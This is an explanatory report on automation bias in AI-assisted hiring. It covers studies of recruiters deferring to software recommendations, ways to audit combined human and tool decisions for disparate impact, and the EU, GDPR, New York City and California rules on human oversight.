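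An employer could go further and remove the recommendation. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared software that recommends an answer with "hypothesis-driven" software, which helps people weigh the evidence for possible answers. Their 290 participants performed equally well with both, but they required less evidence before reaching a judgement when they were given recommendations, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

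In hiring, a lower standard of evidence could lead recruiters to invite more unsuitable applicants and reject fewer suitable ones. Total accuracy might stay the same even though the errors affected different applicants. The experiment is a good reason to test software that presents evidence without a recommendation, but it does not show that such software would make recruiters more accurate.

### Training and feedback

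Training has worked better with older forms of automation than with AI. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which people taught about automation bias and the need to verify the computer's advice performed better than people who were not. Simply prompting people to verify the advice was less effective. In simulated process control, people who had experienced a system's failures during training relied on it less afterwards.

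Both kinds of training used tasks in which people could find out whether the machine was right. Diversity training deals with judgements about people, and its effects on behaviour are less encouraging. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (Yang, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that gave employees their results from an implicit association test on gender and then a lecture on managing stereotypes. The employees' attitudes improved, but they did not select more women as mentors or top employees. This training was closer to a workplace programme than the Washington experiment was, and its results suggest that awareness alone may not change decisions.

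Yang and colleagues also cite a video course that helped people recognise sexist judgements but made them more likely to see sexism where there was none. They were no better at telling sexist judgements from those that weren't. Training recruiters to distrust software could fail in the same way, by making them override right and wrong advice alike.

Feedback on people's own judgments might help, but Yang and colleagues' own experiment did not test whether it makes them less likely to follow bad advice. The 99 participants, who were prone to bias, assessed other people's incomes or credit risk without AI recommendations about them. One group saw figures showing how differently they had rated, for example, men and women. The other received guidance from an AI system that identified the criteria they seemed to be using and suggested fairer ones. The guidance made people reflect more on their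 criteria, but it reduced bias no more than the figures did. Because both groups received feedback, the experiment does not show how much either method reduced bias compared with no feedback.

Feedback on whether advice was right is harder to provide in recruitment, because employers seldom learn how rejected candidates would have performed. Even accurate feedback can make people less willing to use a good program, as it did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments.

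Feedback on a few practice cases is unlikely to be enough to stop people from following bad advice. Cecil and colleagues' participants received detailed feedback on two practice résumés, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters received it on 12 applications. Both groups later accepted some wrong recommendations and rejected some right ones. Neither experiment varied the amount of feedback, so more feedback could still help.

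Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting occasional errors in the software's recommendations and pointing them out to anyone who misses them. Recruiters would then get feedback immediately, rather than after a new employee succeeds or fails. Pointing out the errors seems essential, because people in Beck and colleagues' experiment who saw three wrong suggestions at the start, without being told they were wrong, were no more careful later. An employer would have to use invented applicants or correct the errors before they affected anyone. The employer should also include good recommendations, so that recruiters do not learn to override everything.

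### Holding people accountable

In older flight simulation studies, making people responsible for accurate decisions reduced automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues tried a similar approach in hiring. They told one group that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasons.

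Participants who were told they were responsible felt more responsible, scoring 3.5 on a five-point scale against 2.6 for the others. But they did not check significantly more, and they found about 4.2 of the five suitable applicants in each task, no more than the others did. Just telling recruiters that they are responsible may therefore do little. However, a poor choice had no real consequences in the experiment, and taking part in a study may have made everyone expect some scrutiny.

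Whether accountability helps may depend on what people are held accountable for. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which people made better decisions when they were accountable for how they reached them, but not when they were accountable for the outcome. A manager could apply this by asking recruiters what evidence supported a choice, whether or not they followed the program. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed a version of their teacher experiment to test whether accountability also reduces selective adherence, in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*

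Monitoring could also make recruiters worry about looking dependent on software. In an experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers made a choice before seeing advice that was right 85% of the time, partly so they would know someone was tracking how often they adopted it. The paper notes that employees care about how others see them because this can affect whether they are promoted or dismissed. If an employer treated every change of mind as a weakness, recruiters would have a reason to reject good advice.

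### What an employer could adopt now

An employer could hide recommendations until the recruiter has chosen, with little drawback beyond the extra reading time. The table compares this with the alternatives. "Unclear" means experiments have not separated the measure's effect on following good advice from its effect on following bad advice, or have not compared the measure with a suitable alternative.

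| Measure | Following of bad advice | Following of good advice | Support for use in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing advice | Lower in some tasks, unchanged in others | Unclear, could fall | Moderate, mostly from other fields |
| Practise on planted errors, with feedback | Lower reliance in older process-control training | Could fall | Limited, untested with recruiters |
| Account for reasons behind every choice | Lower in some older simulations | Unclear | Limited |
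| Warn about errors or bias | No clear reduction, though one warning increased checking | Unclear | Weak |
| Take an implicit association test first | Unclear | Unclear | Weak |
| Allow more time | No visible reduction | No visible change | Weak |
| Explain the advice | No reliable reduction | No reliable change | Poor, unless people can check the explanation easily |

A sensible trial would start by having recruiters judge applicants before seeing the software's recommendations, and would add deliberate errors to the recommendations for recruiters who use the software often. The employer should ask for a short reason whether a recruiter accepts or overrides a recommendation, so that overriding takes no extra work. Warnings and links to evidence in the résumé are easy enough to include, but an employer should not count on them to help recruiters catch a biased program. Replacing such a program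 would protect applicants more directly than asking recruiters to resist it.

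## What should an audit measure when a person makes the final decision?

An audit should measure the decisions that the software and its human reviewers produce together. It should then examine the tool and the reviewers separately to find where any disparity arises. Audits of hiring tools usually cover only the tool's output, so they can miss serious problems. A tool that treats two groups alike still leads to unequal decisions if reviewers reject its recommendations more often for one group.

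### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through a stage of hiring. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate for the group selected most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), generally regards a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. This is only a rule of thumb, because a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on very few applicants. Adverse impact does not prove unlawful discrimination, since an employer can try to show that the procedure predicts job performance.

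The ratio of pass rates is not very informative for a tool that rejects few people. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity, but women are five times as likely as men to fail.

When a tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison could mislead an employer that interviews only the top tenth. Half of the men and half of the women might score above the median even though men made up nearly all of the top tenth.

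Under the New York rules, a selection rate can be either the share of a group that the tool put in a category or the share that moved forward in the hiring process. If a recruiter decided who moved forward, the second figure reflects the tool and the recruiter together. The rules do not require auditors to report both figures, so a reader may not know which one a published ratio is based on.

The EEOC guidelines start with the "bottom line", which is the result of the whole selection process for a job. If that result shows adverse impact, the employer should evaluate each component. If it does not, the agencies usually do not examine the components. Starting with the whole process makes sense, but an employer should check the components even when the overall result shows no adverse impact, because reviewers may be correcting for a biased tool and the bias would reappear if they left.

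The guidelines may not remain in effect much longer. The Justice Department has concluded that they are unconstitutional. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the EEOC sent the White House a rule to review on October 16, 2026, that would withdraw the interpretive parts, and planned for it to take effect in January 2027. The impact ratio would still be useful for describing a disparity, whatever its legal standing.

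### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an auditor can learn from a tool's output. The Stanford-led team studied pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The data covered 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants.

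Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, so the tool passed the four-fifths test.

The results changed when the researchers tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for hundreds of tests. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 41,000 more of these applicants' applications would have gone forward.

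Pooling results across jobs hides disparities when they run in opposite directions. Suppose a tool recommends 70% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30% and 50% for finance jobs. If half of each group's applications go to each type of job, the pooled rates are both 50%, even though the tool recommends Black applicants for finance jobs at 0.60 times the rate of White applicants. Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists in no single job, if one group applies more often to jobs with low recommendation rates.

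Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary of their study, overstates the evidence when it says that such tools "increase racial bias". The study has no data on decisions made without the tool, so it cannot show whether the same employers would have treated Black and Asian applicants better or worse without it.

The data also linked each person's applications to different employers, which no single employer's audit could do. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been unrelated and each position had rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. One reason for the difference is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them many times.

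Repeated rejection is not necessarily a mistake. Some people may be less suited to most of the jobs they apply for, and separate recruiters might have kept rejecting them too. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. But the résumés in that experiment were designed to be equally appealing, so there was less reason for the same ones to keep failing. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They did find that nobody was unsuitable for everything, since even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations when 495 of the models assessed 939 applicants.

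The largest gap in the study is that the researchers do not know how hiring managers used the recommendations. They treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, which is reasonable with an average of 2,404 applications per position, though they cite research in which recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted 18% to 31% of the candidates ranked in the bottom half. Someone also had to choose among the recommended applicants, and those choices could have narrowed or widened the racial disparities.

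### How review can preserve a bias or create one

The final selection rate for a group depends on the tool's recommendation rate, *r*, the share of recommended candidates whom reviewers accept, *a*, and the share of other candidates whom they advance anyway, *o*:

final selection rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *o*

The table applies this to two hypothetical employers, each with applicants from groups A and B. At one employer only the tool is biased, and at the other only the reviewers are.

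| | Biased tool: A | Biased tool: B | Even-handed tool: A | Even-handed tool: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the tool | 40% | 24% | 32% | 32% |
| Tool's impact ratio | – | 0.60 | – | 1.00 |
| Recommended candidates accepted | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65% |
| Other candidates advanced | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Final selection rate | 39.0% | 25.4% | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| Final impact ratio | – | 0.65 | – | 0.75 |

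With 1,000 applicants from each group, the biased tool recommends 400 from A and 240 from B. Reviewers accept 360 and 216 of them, then add 30 and 38 from the rest. The additions reduce group B's shortfall only from 144 to 136. To reach a ratio of 0.80 while advancing the same share of each group's remaining candidates, reviewers would have to advance about 26% of those the tool had not recommended, up from 5% now. An employer that bought the tool to save time is unlikely to allow that much extra review.

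The even-handed tool recommends 320 candidates from each group, so it would pass any audit of its output. But reviewers accept 288 of the recommended candidates from A and only 208 from B, so the process fails the four-fifths test. Replacing the tool would not fix this, because the disparity comes from the reviewers' decisions.

Neither employer would spot a problem from the adherence rate, because decisions match the advice about 93% of the time with the biased tool and 89% with the even-handed one.

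A hiring process can also fail an audit when the software and the reviewers would each pass separately. If reviewers choose only from the recommended candidates, the final impact ratio is the product of the ratios for the two stages. A tool with a ratio of 0.85 and reviewers with a ratio of 0.90 produce a final ratio of about 0.77. The audit has to count every applicant, including those the software removed before review, because starting with the shortlist would leave out the tool's share of the disparity.

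### What each measurement can show

An audit of the joint system needs several measurements, because final selection rates reveal a disparity without explaining it.

| Measurement | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Final selection rates by group | Whether the whole process produces a disparity | Whether the tool or the reviewers caused it |
| Unaided baseline | What reviewers choose without advice | Whether those choices are fair or correct |
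| Adherence and override rates, by group and direction of advice | Whether reviewers treat similar advice differently for different groups | Why they do so |
| Accuracy of overrides | Whether departures from the advice improve decisions | Much about candidates nobody hired |
| Review time | Whether a reviewer could have read the file | Whether they thought about it |
| Planted test cases | Whether reviewers catch known errors | How often such errors occur in real use |
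| Recommendations withheld at random | How much the advice changes decisions | Which decisions were right |

An employer can calculate override rates from ordinary records if its software stores both the recommendation and the decision. The records should separate rejections of recommended candidates from approvals of candidates the tool did not recommend, because an overall override rate mixes the two. At the employer with the even-handed tool, reviewers reject 10% of recommended candidates from A and 35% of those from B.

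An auditor can detect the problem sooner with this comparison than with final selection rates. The auditor would need about 130 applicants per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in rejections, but about 500 to detect the resulting difference in final selection rates.

A difference in override rates between groups does not prove prejudice. If the tool overrates candidates from group B, careful reviewers should reject more of its recommendations for them. The selective overrides by judges in Kentucky are ambiguous for a similar reason. *Man and machine* cites research on sentencing in which race, age, marital status and employment all predicted departures from an algorithm's advice. Those findings suggest which factors to examine, but they don't show why the judges departed from the advice. A hiring auditor can better assess whether prejudice explains a difference by comparing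 decisions on candidates with the same score and similar experience, or by asking a second reviewer to judge a sample of the files with names hidden.

### Were the overrides right?

Employers can eventually see how well the people they hired against the tool's advice perform, but not how well the recommended candidates they rejected would have performed. An auditor therefore has evidence on only one kind of override, and that evidence is selective because reviewers presumably advance the most impressive of the candidates the tool marked down. Their success does not show that the tool was wrong about the rest.

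A blind panel could reread a random sample of rejected files, or the employer could interview a few of the rejected candidates. Either check would give a second opinion that the tool has not influenced, though it would not show how the candidates would have performed in the job.

An average can also hide large differences between reviewers. *Man and machine* cites a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. An employer that discouraged overrides because average accuracy was poor would discourage its best reviewers as well as its worst. But identifying the best reviewers takes many decisions per person, and few recruiters override often enough to be scored reliably.

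Review time is easier to measure, but it is mainly useful for identifying reviews that were too fast. Someone who clears 200 applications in ten minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each and cannot have read them. A long review is weak evidence of careful reading, since the file may have been open during a phone call, and in Cecil and colleagues' experiments extra time brought no clear gain in accuracy. Measuring time can also do harm if managers turn it into a target. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its conditions for genuine oversight that overriding the AI should not hurt a reviewer's career under a metric that rewards speed.

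### Planting test cases

An auditor can make up for the missing outcomes by planting cases with known right answers. The simplest is an invented applicant whose file plainly contradicts the recommendation, such as an applicant with no licence whom the tool recommends for a nursing post. The share of such errors that reviewers catch shows how prone they are to automation bias. The auditor should plant correct recommendations too, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

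The errors in the test should also vary in how hard they are to spot. A test that includes only obvious errors, such as missing licences, could give an employer false confidence that reviewers will catch subtler ones, like those that Beck and colleagues' participants usually missed.

Another kind of planted case tests for selective adherence. The auditor writes one résumé, makes versions that suggest the candidate belongs to different groups, and randomly attaches a positive recommendation, a negative one or none to each. Different reviewers see different versions. Comparing their decisions distinguishes selective adherence from an ordinary preference for one group, which the Dutch teacher experiments could not do.

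Planted cases work better for judging a team than an individual reviewer. A reviewer who catches eight of ten errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97% (95% confidence interval). If a whole department catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. The results also depend on reviewers not realising that the applicants are invented, which is harder to ensure if they can look candidates up online.

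### Withholding recommendations at random

The most direct way to measure how a tool affects decisions is to switch off its recommendations for a random share of applications. The decisions reviewers make without the tool provide a baseline from the same people, in the same period and for the same kinds of jobs.

Suppose the employer with the even-handed tool tries this and finds that, without advice, its reviewers advance 30% of group A and 22% of group B. The gap is eight percentage points, the same as with the tool. The reviewers would have produced the disparity anyway, so the employer should work on how they judge candidates. If the unaided rates had been equal, the auditor would instead ask why the even-handed tool had led reviewers to treat the groups differently.

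It is better to withhold recommendations for whole vacancies than for individual applicants, because candidates for one job compete for the same interview places, and an applicant with no mark might look weak beside one with a green tick. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the gap between two groups, an employer would need roughly 2,500 applicants from each group assessed with recommendations and another 2,500 from each assessed without them. Randomising by vacancy would require even more. Large employers and recruitment agencies could get this many applicants, but most companies could not.

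Recruiters who have used a tool for months may have learned to look for whatever it rewards, and they could carry that habit into vacancies where they see no recommendation. If so, withholding the recommendation measures the immediate effect of seeing it, not how recruiters would hire if the employer had never bought the tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to design experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly. An employer could start some new recruiters without the tool and compare them with new recruiters who have it from the beginning.

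Withholding advice is easier to justify than giving bad advice, because every applicant still gets a review the employer considers acceptable. An employer that needs recommendations could randomise between two equally good tools, as Lee and colleagues did in college admissions, but this would not show how reviewers decide without advice.

### Audits that include the recruiters

The Danish study *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* is the closest thing to a published audit of a joint system in hiring. Its records show which candidates recruiters saw, which profiles they opened and whom they contacted, so we can see where women dropped out. Among candidates on the program's list, the ratio of women to men, adjusted for their numbers in the database, was 0.65 for candidates viewed, 0.74 for profiles opened and 0.79 for candidates contacted. Women were already underrepresented when the candidates appeared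 on the screen, and the recruiters reduced the gap. Dividing the last ratio by the first suggests that recruiters were about 22% more likely to contact a woman they had viewed than a man they had viewed.

As in the pymetrics data, results for individual jobs differed widely from the average. Across all the ways recruiters found candidates, the ratio was 0.37 in telecommunications and 1.39 in executive management, and men had the advantage in about 85% of the 87 job categories. Differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance. An employer with similar results would gain little from retraining a few recruiters and more from examining its search software or its approach to particular occupations.

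In a case study from AEQUITAS, a project that develops methods for testing AI systems for bias, researchers interviewed people involved in recruitment at Adecco, a staffing company, and mapped each step from the client's first request to the client's final choice. The matching tool marked down candidates who lived further from the employer. It did not register career gaps, which often disadvantage women, but recruiters tended to infer seniority from age. The tool also did not show recruiters its component scores, so they might misunderstand what a ranking meant.

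The map shows where bias could enter but doesn't measure how much does. AEQUITAS ran its numerical tests only on algorithms, and it acknowledges that fairness in practice depends on how recruiters use and override the recommendations. It suggests logging recruiters' reasons. An auditor could then compare the reasons recruiters give for rejecting similar candidates from different groups.

### Missing data and small samples

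An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. About 60% of the pymetrics applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues think they therefore underestimated total adverse impact, because they missed affected applicants and had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people in a group reported their race. They are probably right about the total, but the ratio for any one position could be too high or too low if people who skip the question do better or worse than those who answer it.

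Collecting less personal data to protect applicants from bias can make that bias harder to measure. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. The researchers therefore had to infer many users' gender from their first names, which worked well in tests but left 5.5% of people unclassified. Names are much less reliable for inferring race than gender.

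Demographic data may become scarcer in the United States. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending larger employers' annual reports on the make-up of their workforce. National Law Review warns that this proposal and a separate plan to drop record-keeping requirements could remove the main federal requirement to collect applicants' demographic data.

European employers face stricter limits on using data about ethnicity, and an applicant who wants a job may not feel free to refuse consent. *Refining Regulation, Policy and Governance for More Effective Mitigation of Intersectional Discrimination* (Keita, 2025) describes a monitoring protocol from the research project FINDHR that uses multiparty computation, a technique that lets organisations calculate a result from their combined data without showing it to each other. For example, if an employer held the hiring decisions and an independent body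 held the applicants' ethnicity, they could calculate selection rates by ethnicity without either seeing the other's data. They could also calculate override rates by group if the employer recorded the tool's recommendations.

Even complete data may cover too few people. If a fair process selects half of all applicants and each of two groups has 30, chance alone will push the impact ratio below 0.80 more than a third of the time. A test of statistical significance prevents most of these false alarms, but it also misses real problems:

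*z* = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1 ÷ *n*<sub>A</sub> + 1 ÷ *n*<sub>B</sub>)]

Here *s* is each group's selection rate, *n* is its number of applicants and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. A *z* of 1.96 or more counts as significant. The uneven reviewers' final rates of 32.2% and 24.2% give a *z* of only 1.3 with 100 applicants in each group, and reaching 1.96 would take about 245 in each. Small employers could combine several years of data for the same job, but a tool or a team of reviewers may change a lot in that time.

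### Secrecy and observation

Vendors usually have the records of recommendations and employers have the records of decisions, so neither can audit the joint system alone. Both also have reasons to keep their records private. Bommasani and colleagues got their data from pymetrics under a confidentiality agreement, and they worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data.

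New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to post the results of bias audits, but researchers have found few. Gerchick et al. (2025) found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an earlier search of 267 employers found 14 audit reports, most of them favourable. The researchers behind that search suspected that companies with bad results had withheld them, since publishing evidence of discrimination could lead to lawsuits. If so, the published ratios are a poor guide to the tools in use.

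Reviewers may also change their behaviour when they know they are being checked, as the Dutch civil servants may have done. A two-week audit that everyone knows about could therefore record an unusually attentive team. Secret monitoring would be unfair to staff and might be unlawful, but an employer can tell reviewers that it logs all decisions and sometimes plants test cases, without saying when. If the checks run all year, the extra care reviewers take when watched becomes part of how the system normally works.

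## What do laws on human oversight expect of the reviewer?

The main laws on AI in hiring expect a reviewer to understand a tool's recommendations and have the power to overrule them. None of them requires an employer to measure how often its reviewers catch the tool's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act names automation bias, but its rules for hiring tools will not apply until December 2, 2027. Other laws already apply in Europe, the United States and the United Kingdom, and several lift some duties if a person makes the real decision.

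### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act classes most software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as "high-risk". Employers may use such software, but its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, has to meet a list of requirements. Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable those people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

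- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

The power to reverse an output matters for errors of omission. Recruiters could not reverse a wrong rejection if a tool hid rejected applicants from them, and the provider would struggle to show that it had met this requirement.

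On automation bias, Article 14 only requires the provider to make awareness possible. An on-screen warning might meet that requirement, but the warning in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment made people check more without clearly improving their choices. A regulator could argue that a warning that changes nothing falls short, because Article 14 also requires effective oversight that aims to minimise risks to fundamental rights.

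Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, the employer can control how many applications a recruiter has to get through in an hour, but the provider cannot.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Article 14 doesn't require a second reviewer for hiring, so a single recruiter can approve a shortlist.

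### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk, suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities. It must also tell candidates that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them.

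Neither article places a duty on the reviewer personally. This is sensible, because even a conscientious recruiter cannot make up for a lack of time. But it means the law depends on the employer to give reviewers enough time and real authority.

Employers may find it easier to document who has the authority to override the tool than to show that anyone uses that authority. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight. Such a chart does not show whether anyone has ever overridden the tool.

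If the employer controls the system's automatically generated logs, it must keep them for at least six months. These logs might not include the recruiter's final decision, which would also be needed to audit overrides.

Reviewers may also lack information about a recruitment tool's limitations because the provider, the company that builds the tool, lacks it too. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on a compliance checklist for recruitment tools built on another company's general-purpose AI model. The provider is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but it may not be able to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer. Punzi and colleagues warn that the employer may then struggle to oversee the tool.

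### Which AI Act rules apply now

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to hiring tools from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, and attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
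|---|---|
| Employers must support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |
| Employers may use sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions (Article 4a) | In force |
| Human oversight of hiring tools (Articles 14 and 26) | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| Commission guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Draft published May 19, 2026 |

Most of the standards are still unpublished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as in development. But companies cannot count on another delay. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear.

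Some hiring tools may escape the rules for much longer. The Act will cover a system on the market before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption applies to a type and model, so a vendor that first sold a ranking tool in November 2027 could sell the same tool to new employers in 2029 without meeting Article 14. Those employers would be exempt from Article 26 too. Hiring software changes often, so many tools may soon lose the exemption, but vendors have a reason to describe their updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

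For now, the AI literacy duty is the part of the Act most directly relevant to a reviewer's competence. Employers originally had to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy. Since July they have had to take measures to support its development, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The new Article 4a could make audits of the joint system easier, though it does not require employers to look for bias. The European Union acknowledges in the amending law that harmful bias can come from the organisations that use a system as well as from its provider. Article 4a therefore lets employers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough.

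### Adding a reviewer does not make a tool low-risk

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by requiring a person to approve the tool's output, because classification depends on what the system is for. The reviewer's role can matter only as evidence that the tool does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work, which could exempt it from those rules. A tool that profiles people cannot use this exemption.

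The European Commission gives examples from recruitment. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override its rankings, because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. A background-check tool whose output heavily influences who advances is also high-risk, even though human review is formally part of the process. A program that schedules interviews or confirms a professional licence is exempt.

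These examples account for deference without requiring proof that it occurs in a particular company. They also allow useful checks, since a tool that looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring decisions can be exempt.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatic rejection of a job application is a standard example. The main exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

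Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human signature were enough to avoid it, an employer could still let software make the decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, notes that many risks of discrimination are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated. It cites a warning that people may "rubber stamp" a computer's recommendation because they lack the time, context or skills to judge it.

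The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman might have had no effective remedy, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could deny making a decision.

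The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores job applicants for employers. If recruiters draw strongly on the scores, Article 22 could cover the scoring itself, and the vendor would need to meet one of the exceptions and provide the safeguards. But SCHUFA was about credit, and the court did not say how much reliance counts as strong. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

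That finding concerns what happens after a negative output. An overall adherence rate can obscure this. Suppose recruiters interview half of the applicants a tool recommends and 2% of those it does not. They override many of its positive recommendations, but an applicant with a low score is still in much the same position as the woman in the SCHUFA case.

The employer could respond that its recruiters would have rejected nearly all of those applicants anyway. Having recruiters assess applicants without the score would help to test this. The judgment does not require such a comparison, so courts may treat close agreement between recruiters' decisions and the score as strong reliance without knowing how much the score changed those decisions.

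In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would let employers automate more decisions openly, with the article's safeguards, and give them less reason to add a token reviewer. The proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not amend Article 22.

### New York City's Local Law 144

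New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before they use it, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if employers use its score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of the following:

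- relies solely on the output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

If recruiters usually defer to a hiring tool, it may dominate their decisions even if the employer's policy describes it as one factor among several. The employer could still decide that the law doesn't cover the tool because recruiters also read the résumés.

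Formal weights can also be misleading. Suppose an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 30% and two human ratings 35% each. The tool's scores range from 20 to 90, while recruiters rate nearly everyone between 65 and 75. Two candidates' totals can then differ by up to 21 points because of the tool's score, but usually by no more than 7 because of the two human ratings combined. The tool would largely determine the ranking, even though on a literal reading it does not have more weight than any other criterion.

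The third condition is also hard to apply to partial deference. A recruiter who prefers one candidate and switches after seeing the recommendation has arguably let the tool overrule a human conclusion. But if the recruiter sees the tick first and glances at the résumé to confirm it, there is no separate conclusion for the tool to overrule. Because of that glance, the employer may still be able to argue that the recruiter did not rely solely on the tool. The law could therefore fail to cover the tools whose bias reviewers are most likely to let through. Even where the law applies, the required audit compares groups' outcomes and does not test whether reviewers catch mistakes.

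### California and Colorado

California has two sets of rules that differ in how they treat human reviewers. Its civil rights regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to any automated system that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. They still apply when a person reviews the system's output. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias.

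The state's privacy regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. Those rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, including in hiring. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who accepts a recommendation without thinking would not meet the second condition, although a business may find it hard to tell when this happens.

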